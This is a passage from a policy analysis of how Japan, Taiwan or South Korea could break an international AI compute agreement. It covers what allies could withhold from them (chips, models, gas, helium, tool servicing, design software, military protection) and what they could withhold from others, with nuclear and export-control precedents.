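Japan's grid can easily supply a cluster of this size, since 110 megawatts is less than 0.1% of the national peak demand of around 160 gigawatts. Osaka's region also has seven working nuclear reactors, the most of any region in Japan. But new data centres wait eight to ten years for a grid connection in Tokyo and three to five in Osaka, according to an estimate from the property company JLL cited by Mingtiandi. Construction also takes time. A 25-megawatt data centre in Osaka that broke ground in December 2025 will open in 2028, according to estie's *Tokyo Tatemono Breaks Ground on Hyperscale Data Center in Osaka’s Nanko Area*.

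Sakai is attractive because it avoids most of this delay. Sharp, a Japanese company that Taiwan's Foxconn controls, made television screens there until 2024, and the factory already had a large power supply and cooling water. KDDI agreed to buy its part of the plant in April 2025 and opened its data centre about nine months later, in January 2026. Mobile World Live's *KDDI closes deal for Osaka AI data centre* reports that the purchase included the electrical facilities as well as the land and buildings.

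SoftBank has been slower with its own part. In June 2024 it expected a centre of more than 150 megawatts to be in full operation in 2025 (SoftBank, 2024), but by March 2025 the expected start was 2026. Noetra will probably use this part of the plant, since SoftBank is a core member and the planned capacity is similar. If so, the site could have enough power well before June 2028, and the government might have it ready within a year if it sped up the work. The site would still need the chips, which Japan has to import.

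SoftBank's *Building for the AI Era* (2026) describes another large data centre that the company is building at Tomakomai in Hokkaido. It should start with about 50 megawatts and could later grow to more than 300. The first stage could power Rubin chips equivalent to about 60,000 H100s.

### Adoption before research

Japan's AI policy has focused mostly on getting people to use AI. An official survey found that only 27% of people in Japan had used generative AI in fiscal 2024, compared with 69% in the United States and 81% in China. A 2025 law promotes AI and has no penalties for developers, and the national plan that followed in December aims to raise use to 80%. The government also wants 10 million AI-equipped robots at work by 2040, according to CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026). These priorities are sensible because Japan is short of workers.

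This policy has slowed Japan's development of the skills needed for a breakout. Since 2024, GENIAC has spread its computing subsidies over dozens of companies, many of which adapt models for a single industry. This leads to useful products, but it gives few engineers experience in keeping thousands of GPUs working on one model for months.

FRONTia changes this by putting far more money into one developer. Besides robots, NEDO cites concerns that foreign companies' business decisions could shape Japan's AI and that foreign governments' export rules could affect the market for general-purpose models. METI's governing board can revise the project's targets every year as the technology changes. If ministers decided that a strong general model mattered more than robots, they could redirect Noetra at the next review without passing a law or buying more chips.

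## What allies and foreign suppliers could cut off

Noetra can't open its cluster unless Nvidia delivers the chips, which the US government could forbid. Taiwan and South Korea also depend on other countries for fuel, gases, machine parts, software and much of their defence. If one of the three states broke an AI agreement, its allies could withhold any of these.

Most cut-offs would take effect too slowly to stop a training run on chips the state already had. They would do more to keep the state from getting those chips beforehand or building a larger fleet afterwards. The table starts with the supplies a state would lose soonest.

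| Dependency | Who controls it | Main legal power | How long supplies would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| US frontier models | American developers, US government | US export controls | No stock; access can end the same day |
| Nvidia chips | Nvidia, US government | US export controls | Deliveries stop at once; installed chips keep working |
| Natural gas | Australia, Qatar, the United States and others | Export approvals in each country | 11 or 12 days in Taiwan |
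| Helium | Mainly the United States since 2026 | US export controls | Six weeks to six months, longer with recycling |
| Machine parts and servicing | ASML, American toolmakers | Dutch export licences, US export controls | Unpublished; probably weeks to months for EUV machines |
| Chip design software | Three companies, mostly American | US export controls | Until current licences expire, often two or three years |
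| Military protection | US president and Congress | Defence treaties, Taiwan Relations Act | A year's notice to end either treaty; none for Taiwan |

### Models and chips

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 is very good at finding weaknesses in software, and Fable 5 is a version with stronger safeguards that Anthropic had released to the public three days earlier. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order followed a warning from an American company that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

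The department eased the order on 26 June for a group of trusted American organisations and withdrew it on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the European Union had negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos and lost it within days. The G7 countries have since discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, which would presumably exclude a state that had just broken an AI agreement.

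The legal basis for the order was weak. The department relied on a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies, and on a regulation about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely doesn't count as an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. One of Anthropic's customers sued, but Anthropic had already complied, and a state in the middle of a breakout couldn't wait for a court to decide.

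*Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) reports that in South Korea, the Korea Internet & Security Agency, SK Telecom and Samsung all lost access to Mythos, which they had received only that month. The science ministry said at first that it was checking the facts and discussing a response with the Office of National Security. Lim Jong-in, a professor of cybersecurity at Korea University, urged the government to use the country's strength in chipmaking to win trusted status, because replacing the leading models would be extremely difficult.

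The government decided to build its own model anyway. In July the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, announced that South Korea would have a cybersecurity model by the end of the year, made by training its existing national models on security data (Park (2026), in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*). Naver Cloud won the project in September.

A breakout team that lost access to American models would write code and run experiments more slowly, though open-weight models could replace some of the help. But each restriction also gives allies more reason to depend less on American models, so the longer-term effect may be to strengthen their own AI capacity. An 18-day restriction that wasn't aimed at South Korea still gave the country another reason to buy GPUs and train engineers.

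The Commerce Department can stop chip sales by letter too. In August 2022 it told Nvidia to immediately stop selling A100s and H100s to China without a licence. Sales to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan don't normally need a licence today, but the department could require one just as quickly. Japan would then have no Rubins for its site at Sakai, and South Korea would lose any Rubins and Blackwells it had not yet received.

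Chips already installed would keep working for years. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 H100s in 2024, faults in the GPUs and their memory interrupted the run about 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, even if every fault had ruined a GPU, the fleet would have lost only about 9% of its chips in a year. A state without Nvidia's support would lose access to spare parts and software fixes, but this would matter little during a training run of a month or two.

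### The foreign direct product rule

Many of the suppliers that matter in a breakout are not American. Washington's main tool for controlling them is the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to goods made abroad with American technology.

If Taiwan seized its customers' chips and the United States wanted to stop SK hynix from selling memory to Taiwan, officials would first look at how the memory is made. The US foreign direct product rule can apply if production depends on certain American software or technology, or on important machines that are themselves products of American technology. Every advanced fab meets this condition because they all use machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA.

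The rule also applies only to countries or organisations that the Commerce Department has named, so the department would have to publish a new rule covering Taiwan or add particular Taiwanese buyers to its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations. Once the product and the buyer both qualify, the memory falls under US law even if it has never entered the United States. SK hynix would need a licence, which the department would refuse. If it shipped without one, the department could fine it up to twice the value of the sale and cut off its supply of American machines, parts and software.

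The best-known case involved Taiwan. In May 2020 the department applied the rule to chips that foundries made to designs by Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company. TSMC earned about 14% of its revenue from Huawei but immediately stopped taking the company's orders. The department gave foundries 120 days to ship wafers already in production, and TSMC's deliveries ended in mid-September. By then the department had extended the rule to almost any chip sold to Huawei. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021. Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, kept selling to Huawei from its foreign factories and paid a $300 million penalty in 2023.

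The Huawei case also shows the rule's limits. Huawei stockpiled chips before the deadline. By 2023 it was selling a phone with an advanced processor made in China, and it later got AI dies from TSMC through another Chinese company. A state expecting a cut-off would stockpile too, though inspectors might notice unusual purchases of memory or spare parts.

The United States has also used the rule against a whole country. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States applied the rule to a wide range of goods bound for Russia and exempted allies that adopted similar controls. South Korea was not on the first list of exempt countries, but it announced its own controls within about a week and got an exemption.

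The rule would therefore be very effective at making foreign suppliers cut off a state in breach, since SK hynix or Tokyo Electron would lose far more by disobeying than by giving up one customer. It would have much less effect on the state's own companies once the government had taken them over. TSMC's managers, for example, would want to obey Washington, but Taiwanese police could stop them from shipping chips abroad.

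### Natural gas

Taiwan gets about 48% of its electricity from liquefied natural gas and stores enough for only 11 or 12 days. In 2025, 34% of its gas imports came from Qatar, 34% from Australia and 10% from the United States, according to *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (Simorre, 2026). Exporting governments control these sales. The US Department of Energy has to approve exports to countries without a suitable free-trade agreement, which include Taiwan and Japan. Australia can limit exports when its own supply is short, though neither government designed these powers to punish an ally.

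Taiwan lost a large gas supplier during the war with Iran. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz in March 2026 and damaged Ras Laffan, Qatar's main gas complex. No Qatari gas reached Taiwan in April or May, according to S&P Global (2026). CPC, Taiwan's state gas importer, replaced it by buying about seven extra shiploads a month on the open market, at prices that had roughly doubled. Deliveries from the United States more than tripled from a year earlier.

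Taiwan's economy ministry said in May that there had been no electricity shortages since the war began, and that it had secured enough gas through September (Energy Connects' *Taiwan Estimates It Has Enough Gas Supply Through September* (2026)). The war's damage was financial. In August, Taipower expected its fuel bill for the year to rise by more than NT$120 billion ($3.8 billion), according to Focus Taiwan's *Fuel costs estimated to increase over NT$120 billion in 2026* (2026).

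But friendly governments wanted to help Taiwan. Some of the replacement shiploads had been heading to Japan and South Korea, and suppliers redirected them to Taiwan, reportedly with both countries' agreement. After a breach of an AI agreement, the same governments might cut off the gas instead. If Australia and the United States both stopped selling to Taiwan, it would lose 43% of its gas, based on 2025 figures, and about a fifth of its electricity. Qatar and Russia could in theory replace some of this if the strait were open and Taiwan were willing to pay.

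A cut of this size would hurt the country badly but might not stop a training run. Oxford Economics' *Silicon's Achilles heel is energy supply* (2026) forecasts that Taiwan would at first protect its chip factories and pass the shortage on to households and smaller manufacturers. Taiwan keeps two idle coal units at Hsingda that can generate 2,100 megawatts, about 19 times what the hypothetical fleet would need. A government already willing to anger its allies could probably keep one data centre running, but power shortages in the rest of the country might soon force it from office.

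South Korea and Japan are less exposed because they get a smaller share of their electricity from gas and have working nuclear reactors. This is partly why Japanese utilities needed relatively few extra shiploads during the crisis.

### Helium and other materials

Fabs use helium to carry heat away from wafers and to find leaks, and no other gas is a practical substitute. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) cites a physicist's estimate that neon might cost 10,000 times as much. Qatar made about 30% of the world's supply before the war.

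Taiwan got about 86% of its imported helium from Qatar in 2025, according to customs data compiled by Simorre. Firstpost puts the share at 30%, but the customs figure is probably more accurate, even though it includes small amounts of other gases. South Korea got 64.7% from Qatar, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat to chipmaking*. Both countries therefore lost most of their usual supply within weeks.

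Their fabs kept running without Qatar's helium. Hutcheson (2026), in *The Chip Insider®–The Iran War's Helium disconnect update*, found no measurable effect on chip sales or production after ten weeks. TSMC said it expected no significant impact. Smaller Taiwanese chipmakers waited longer for deliveries and earned less, but avoided shutdowns. In November Qatar's helium was still off the market, and a chemist who follows the subject had not heard of any plant closing. South Korea's chip exports reached a record $63 billion that month, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record*. Higher memory prices explain part of that record, but factories could hardly have reached it if they were short of helium.

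Stocks bought the fabs some time. Estimates range from about six weeks for a typical chipmaker to between four and six months for Samsung and SK hynix. Recycling makes a stock last longer:

Weeks of supply = stock ÷ (weekly use × (1 − share recycled))

TSMC recovers 80% to 90% of the helium it uses. A stock equal to six weeks of its total use would therefore last 30 to 60 weeks with no deliveries at all, provided the recycling equipment kept working. That is longer than most of the breakouts considered so far. (If the six-week estimate already allows for recycling, six weeks is all the fab has.)

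The other main reason chipmakers kept getting helium was their buying power. They use about a quarter of the world's helium and can outbid nearly everyone else, as an analyst at Moody's explains in Petroni and Orru, *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*. Storage caverns also hold more helium than the chip industry uses in a year. One of the largest is in Texas, and the United States was the biggest producer even before the war. By July the country had become the leading source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to Wang (2026), in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*.

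The episode is therefore good evidence that the fabs can survive losing Qatari helium, but only weak evidence that they could survive an American embargo. Such an embargo would be more dangerous while Qatar is shut, because few alternatives remain apart from Russia. China temporarily banned its own helium exports in July (Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*). The head of Taiwan's chip industry association has suggested a national helium reserve, which would make commercial sense and would also make an embargo less effective.

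Helium is one of many materials that a fab can't easily replace. South Korea gets 90% of its bromine, which chipmakers use to form circuits, from Israel. When the war started, South Korea's trade ministry began reviewing 14 chip materials and types of equipment for which the country relies heavily on the Middle East, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two week clock*.

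### Machine servicing

An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at about 50,000 drops of molten tin every second. The tin gradually dirties a large mirror, and engineers have to replace the mirror and other parts regularly. ASML is the only maker of most of these parts. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, and the United States also has influence over them, partly because ASML builds the light source in San Diego.

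China offers the best evidence of what happens when servicing stops. In October 2022 the United States barred Americans from supporting advanced chipmaking there. Within days, American toolmakers pulled their staff out of YMTC, a Chinese memory company, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers. YMTC kept its fab running and has since expanded, partly with Chinese machines. But YMTC has no EUV machines, and nobody is known to have kept one running for long without ASML's help.

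TSMC could probably keep producing longest after a cutoff because it has the most EUV machines and could strip some for parts. ASML's staff in Taiwan are also mostly local, and some might keep working under government orders. Output would still fall over several months. This would hardly matter for a small fleet of AI chips, since 40,000 B300s need only about 2,200 good-quality wafers, a tiny fraction of a month's production. Samsung has fewer machines and would need more wafers because its chips are less powerful. Rapidus would be worst off because it still needs its suppliers' engineers to get its fab working.

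ASML might be able to act much faster. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the company had told Dutch officials it could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if China invaded. If ASML disabled them after a breach, EUV production could stop within hours. TSMC's engineers might prevent this by disconnecting the machines first, but they would then lose remote support.

### Design software

Chip designers rely on software from Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, a German-owned company based largely in the United States. Together the three have roughly three-quarters of the market. In late May 2025 the US Commerce Department required all three to get licences for sales to China. It dropped the requirement about five weeks later, under a deal in which China agreed to resume exports of rare earths, metals needed for strong magnets.

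A cut-off of chip-design software would take the longest to affect a breakout. Customers usually run the software on their own computers with licence keys that last two or three years, and a finished design needs no further licence. TSMC could keep making Nvidia's dies, and Samsung could keep making the Rebel100. South Korea would have trouble adapting the Rebel100 for training once its keys expired, because the vendors also supply bug fixes and the files that match their software to each foundry's process. Rapidus would suffer more, since its customers need the same software to use its process design kit.

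### Military protection

South Korea and Japan both have defence treaties with the United States, which keeps about 28,500 troops in South Korea and 55,000 in Japan. The United States or its ally can end either treaty with a year's notice. Taiwan has had no such treaty since 1980. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 commits the United States to making defensive weapons available to Taiwan but leaves the president and Congress to decide whether to defend it.

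Withdrawing US protection wouldn't shut down any GPUs, but it might deter a government from attempting a breakout, because North Korea or China could react to a public break with Washington long before the year's notice ran out. Taiwan would have the most to fear. CSIS's *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan’s Unique Energy Security Challenge* points out that China could cut off the island's energy with a naval blockade. Taiwan has only 11 or 12 days of gas in reserve, which would be a much bigger problem in a blockade than during a temporary loss of Australian and American supplies.

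Washington also faces a risk, because a state that doubts American protection has more reason to want a powerful weapon of its own. South Korea began its nuclear weapons programme because of such doubts.

### The nuclear precedent

In 1971 the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops from South Korea. President Park Chung-hee soon started a secret programme to build a nuclear bomb. South Korea arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, and tried to buy a suitable research reactor from Canada.

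American officials realised what Park was doing by late 1974. They pressed France and Canada not to sell, threatened to hold up loans for South Korea's nuclear power stations, and warned that the whole relationship, including defence, was at risk. South Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975 and cancelled the French plant in January 1976. Secret research continued on a smaller scale for several years.

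The United States twice pressed Taiwan into stopping its nuclear weapons programme. Taiwan had a Canadian research reactor that was good at making plutonium, and it was building facilities to extract the plutonium. In 1976 it promised not to reprocess fuel, and it dismantled the facilities over the next two years. The United States had strong leverage because it supplied the fuel for Taiwan's nuclear power stations. Taiwan's military revived the work in the 1980s, reportedly aiming to be able to build a bomb within three to six months of deciding to. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official in the programme who had been informing the CIA for years, fled to the United States. Washington demanded that Taiwan close the reactor, and Taiwan did so within about two months.

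Washington treated Japan differently. President Jimmy Carter's administration objected to Japan's new reprocessing plant at Tokai in 1977 but let it open after months of negotiation. A 1988 agreement gave Japan advance permission to reprocess fuel for 30 years, and either side can now end it with six months' notice. At the end of 2024, Japan had about 8.6 tonnes of separated plutonium on its own territory, enough for more than a thousand bombs by the International Atomic Energy Agency's measure of 8 kilograms each. Japan keeps the material under international inspection, and no one has found evidence of a weapons programme.

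| Case | What Washington used | Time from discovery or demand to result | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1974–76 | Loans, foreign suppliers, defence ties | Just over a year | Cancelled the reprocessing plant |
| Taiwan, 1976–78 | Reactor fuel, defence ties | Up to two years | Dismantled reprocessing facilities, later revived the programme |
| Taiwan, 1988 | Evidence from an informant, reactor fuel, defence ties | About two months | Closed the reactor |
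| Japan, 1977 | Control over American-supplied fuel | Several months | Kept its fuel cycle, under inspection |

These cases are fairly strong evidence that Washington would try to stop an ally's AI breakout, and that Taiwan and South Korea would take its threats seriously. Taiwan's second attempt suggests that a promise made under pressure may not last. Washington's treatment of Japan suggests that an ally can keep most of what it needs for a breakout if it has a commercial reason, accepts inspectors and stays on good terms with the United States. Noetra's cluster could easily meet all three conditions.

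The comparison with AI is weakest on timing. South Korea needed foreign plants that would have taken years to build, so Washington had time to spend a year on diplomacy. A training run of 10²⁶ operations might take Taiwan or South Korea only seven or eight months, and South Korea could finish one of 10²⁴ in days. Pressure could still stop the larger run if it worked as quickly as it did in 1988, but if it took as long as it did in 1975, the run would already be finished.

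An AI breakout is also harder to undo than a nuclear one. Inspectors can seal a reactor and ship its fuel abroad, and when they did this in Taiwan, little was left of its nuclear work. A trained model is a file that a government can copy in minutes and hide on a few disks. After training ends, allies can punish the state or limit the number of chips it has to run the model, but they can't be sure of eliminating every copy.

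Another difference is that the 1970s programmes broke commitments the two states had made, or were under pressure to make, as part of a treaty that most countries supported. An AI agreement would be new. If the United States had recently left it or exempted its own companies from it, South Korea and Japan would take US threats much less seriously.

### Would Washington keep up the pressure?

In 1975 the United States could hurt South Korea without much harm to itself, but today it would have to punish the countries that make its AI chips. An embargo on helium, gas or machine parts that closed TSMC's fabs would also cut off Nvidia, Apple and the American military's suppliers. TSMC's Arizona plant and Intel could replace only a small part of the output. The Moody's analyst cited by Petroni and Orru thinks the US has a huge interest in stable chip supplies, and American exports of helium and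 gas to East Asia rose sharply during the Hormuz crisis. In 2025 Washington dropped a restriction on design software within weeks once China withheld something the US needed, which also suggests it might not sustain an embargo that hurt its own supplies.

This objection is convincing for measures that would close the factories. Washington might threaten such measures or impose them briefly, but it would probably look for a way out before American companies ran short of chips. It might keep them in place anyway if it believed the model was dangerous enough, as it has accepted large economic losses in wartime before.

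Narrower measures would hurt the United States much less. Refusing to sell 27,500 GPUs to Noetra would cost Nvidia about $2–3 billion in sales, and Nvidia could easily find other buyers. Cutting off a ministry's access to American models, freezing officials' assets or delaying weapons deliveries would hurt the United States even less. It could keep these measures up for years without forcing any fab to close. South Korea and Japan are more vulnerable to these measures than Taiwan, because both plan to import the chips they would need, while Taiwan's government could take chips already on the island.

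## What the three states can withhold from others

The three states could also cut off supplies to other countries. Taiwan could withhold AI chips, South Korea memory, and Japan photoresist or build-up film. This is supply leverage, the power to slow another state's AI development by withholding a part, material or machine. It makes the other state wait longer for chips, but the state that uses it doesn't get its own chips any sooner. If Japan stopped exporting photoresist, for example, that would not speed up delivery of Noetra's GPUs.

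### How a cut-off works

A cut-off stops only new chips, so its effect depends on how many more the target needs. Suppose a state has 200,000 H100-equivalents, expects 50,000 more each month and can add them to a training run as they arrive. At 40% utilisation, a run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations, about the size of today's largest, would take nine months. If deliveries stopped on the first day, it would take 19 months. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about two weeks either way. Withholding chips is therefore strong leverage against a state trying to match the largest training runs, but nearly useless against one that already has enough chips to exceed a low limit on training compute.

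The effect also takes time, because goods already in production keep moving through the supply chain. The estimates below are for a large foreign buyer such as Nvidia and are based on its probable memory stocks and the five to six months it takes to make a GPU.

| What stops | Who could stop it | When new AI chips would run short |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips and servers | Taiwan | Within days or weeks |
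| HBM | South Korea | After three to four months |
| Build-up film | Japan | Probably after several months, depending on substrate makers' stocks |
| Photoresist | Japan | Five to six months after the fabs' stocks ran out |
| Coater-developers | Japan | Existing lines could run for years, but new ones could not open |

During that time the target would look for substitutes. It might find another supplier, accept a worse material, buy from smugglers or learn to make the item itself.

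A government must also be able to stop the supply. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish activities on a state's territory from those of companies with headquarters there, and warn that neither gives a government control by itself. Swiss companies, for example, hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Japan could stop the American company Micron from shipping memory from Hiroshima, but it would find it harder to control whom a Japanese company's factory in Europe sells to.

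### Japan's restrictions on South Korea in 2019

In July 2019, Japan restricted exports of three chemicals to South Korea during a dispute over compensation for Koreans forced to work for Japanese companies in the Second World War. The chemicals were hydrogen fluoride, which fabs use to etch and clean wafers; photoresist for EUV machines; and fluorinated polyimide, a film used in display screens. Japan's stated reason was national security. Exporters had been able to cover many shipments with one licence, but now they needed a licence for each shipment, which the government could refuse.

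Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea fell by 83.7% between June and July, to 479 tons, according to The Japan Times (2019). Japan approved the first hydrogen fluoride shipment under the new rules about two months after they began, and had by then approved two shipments of photoresist (The Korea Post's *Japan OKs 1st shipment of hydrogen fluoride to S. Korea*). South Korea's purchases of chip-grade hydrogen fluoride from Japan fell from $66.9 million in 2018 to $36.3 million in 2019 and $9.4 million in 2020, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Due to the semiconductor boom... Japan's hydrofluoric acid imports increased again*.

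Yet neither Samsung nor SK hynix reported a production stoppage. Both had stocks and found other suppliers before the stocks ran out. The figures below come from *S. Korea's materials and components reliance on Japan declined across the board*.

| Chemical | Japan's share of South Korean imports, July 2018 to June 2019 | Share in the year from July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 42.9% | 9.0% |
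| Photoresist | 92.9% | 84.9% |

South Korea replaced more of the hydrogen fluoride than the table shows, because import figures leave out what its own companies began to make. Soulbrain, for example, learned to produce the liquid form. Samsung adopted some domestic products at the government's request, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Export Restrictions Backfire on Japanese Companies*, so they may not have been its first choice on quality. Chipmakers also turned to Chinese suppliers. ETNews considered this a possible long-term danger, because China produces the raw acid, while Japan imports and refines it.

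Photoresist was much harder to replace. South Korea was still buying 85% of its photoresist imports from Japan two years later. But Japan had kept licensing exports, and Samsung reportedly bought some photoresist from a Belgian joint venture of the Japanese company JSR, so the episode is weak evidence of how a full embargo would affect Samsung's fabs or South Korea more broadly.

Japan's restrictions on exports to South Korea are better evidence of what happens to the supplier. Stella Chemifa, a Japanese maker of hydrogen fluoride, saw its quarterly operating profit fall by 88% from a year earlier (The Asia Business Daily's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports*). The American company DuPont announced a photoresist plant in South Korea. When chip demand boomed in 2021, South Korea's purchases of Japanese hydrogen fluoride rose by 18.6%, but Japan's share of imports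 rose only from 12.9% to 13.6%. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. A state can probably use this kind of leverage at full strength only once, because its customers spend the following years reducing their dependence on it.

### Huawei without foreign memory

Huawei is an example of an AI chipmaker facing a longer cut-off from a part that is hard to copy. In December 2024 the United States barred sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, including South Korean HBM. The South Korean government did not choose the ban, though its country's companies would have supplied most of the withheld memory.

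Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the rule took effect, according to Epoch AI. That was enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. Its median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends this year:

| Source of memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that isn't HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
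| Stockpiled foreign HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

So Huawei has used nearly every kind of substitute at once. Half its chips have no HBM, so they suit only part of the work of running a model. The 1.5 million chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million from Nvidia. Huawei's total is under 4% of Nvidia's, and would reach only 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

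For later years, Epoch AI estimated how many AI chips Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM. It used estimates that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will put 30,000 wafers a month into HBM at the end of 2026, rising to 100,000 at the end of 2028. It assumed that Huawei would get 75% of that memory at first and 65% later, as other Chinese chip designers compete for it, and that it would take five months to get from wafer to finished chip. On these assumptions, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers provided that year, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

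In the model, South Korea's leverage also shrinks. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Huawei stays far behind because Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7-fold to 9-fold. By 2028 Huawei's main problem will be its logic dies, so the lack of access to TSMC's processes and ASML's machines will hold China back more than the lack of Korean memory.

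One per cent of Nvidia's output is far too little to compete in a race, but it could be plenty to breach a fixed limit. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are each about half as fast as an H100, so together they equal roughly 120,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they could do 10²⁶ operations in 24 days. Huawei's immature software would probably lengthen that, but only to weeks or a few months. Two years of withholding memory has kept China from matching American computing power, but China can still train a large model.

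### If Taiwan's chips stopped

A general halt in Taiwanese exports would reach far beyond AI. To estimate the damage from such a shock, Epoch AI traced chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. A German carmaker might buy nothing from Taiwan, while the firm that makes its brake controllers buys a lot. The tables make it possible to follow these indirect purchases. If A stands for the inputs each industry needs per dollar of output, then

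Total inputs needed = A + A² + A³ + …

where the first term covers an industry's own purchases, the second its suppliers' purchases, and so on. Epoch AI found China 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. That is plausible for a country that assembles so much of the world's electronics.

Estimates from input-output tables are normally calculated as if each industry uses its inputs in fixed proportions. This can overstate long-run damage, because firms redesign products to work around a shortage. It can also understate the damage in the first months, when a missing chip worth a few dollars prevents a car from being completed.

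The comparison probably reverses for AI computing. The United States has received most of the AI compute sold since 2022, nearly all of it through Taiwan, while export controls have already cut China off from most of that supply. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that a war would disrupt China's chip production less than America's supply. The paper says the United States might still keep its lead, because it would stop selling chips to China and would have TSMC's fab in Arizona.

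Insurance Journal (2026) gives estimates that put first-year losses from a war over Taiwan at 23% of GDP for South Korea and 14.7% for Japan, compared with 11% for China and 6.6% for the United States. War would destroy much more than the chip trade, so these figures are at best upper bounds on the losses from an export ban. But they suggest why Taiwan would want to aim a ban at one country.

### Export controls of their own

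In September 2025 Taiwan announced limits on chip exports to a single country, South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's office there and wanted it moved out of the capital. Taiwan suspended the limits two days later, after South Africa asked for talks. South Africa is a small customer with little means of retaliating, so the case is a poor guide to what Taiwan would dare to do against China or the United States.

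Taiwan's export controls on China increasingly follow Washington's. Taiwan put Huawei and the Chinese foundry SMIC on its own restricted list in June 2025, and has since moved to punish illicit exports of AI servers to China with up to five years in prison (Tom's Hardware, *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*). Under a trade agreement with the United States, the economy ministry also plans to align its rules with the American foreign direct product rule (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*).

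How close that alignment has to be is unsettled. Yee (2026) examines the question in *The U.S.-Taiwan ART's Export Control Puzzle*. A Taiwanese researcher cited in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) wants the government to check older American listings one by one instead of copying them all. If Taiwan automatically refuses whomever Washington refuses, it has less leverage because it has less to offer either side in a negotiation.

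Japan has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023, with easier terms for about 40 friendly countries and regions. The rules don't name China, but it was the obvious target. Tightening them would be expensive for Japan, since China provided more than 40% of Tokyo Electron's sales in the year to March 2024. Chen and Tozzi (2026) argue in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* that the United States must rally its partners to keep such machines from China. Japan's cooperation is valuable to Washington because American controls alone would leave Chinese fabs free to buy from Tokyo Electron.

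### Factories moving to the United States

The United States is trying to depend less on Taiwan for chips. It made 37% of the world's chips in 1990 and less than 10% in 2024, according to the Commerce Department. Under a deal signed in January 2026, Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan will provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees to support further investment (U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*). In return, the United States will cap its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15%.

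The deal rewards companies for building in the United States by exempting more of their imports from future chip tariffs. A company building a plant for 10,000 wafers a month could import the equivalent of 25,000 a month duty-free during construction, and 15,000 once the plant was finished. So even the United States seems to expect Taiwan to keep supplying many chips for years.

TSMC said in 2025 that about 30% of its 2-nanometre and more advanced capacity would eventually be in Arizona. That would noticeably weaken Taiwan's leverage, because the United States could prioritise AI chips at the Arizona plants and let phone makers run short. But TSMC has been flying Arizona dies to Taiwan for packaging. Until large packaging plants open in the United States, Taiwan could still withhold chips made from those dies.

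Moving fabs does little to reduce Japan's leverage and might increase it, because each new plant needs photoresist and coater-developers. American chipmakers spend about $27 billion a year on equipment and materials, 95% of it with companies based in the United States, Europe or Japan, according to a trade association report described by Liang and Wang (2026) in *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests*. Only 68% of these goods come from factories in those places.

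### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, is the closest thing to a club of chip-supplying states. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on spreading access to AI (ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026)).

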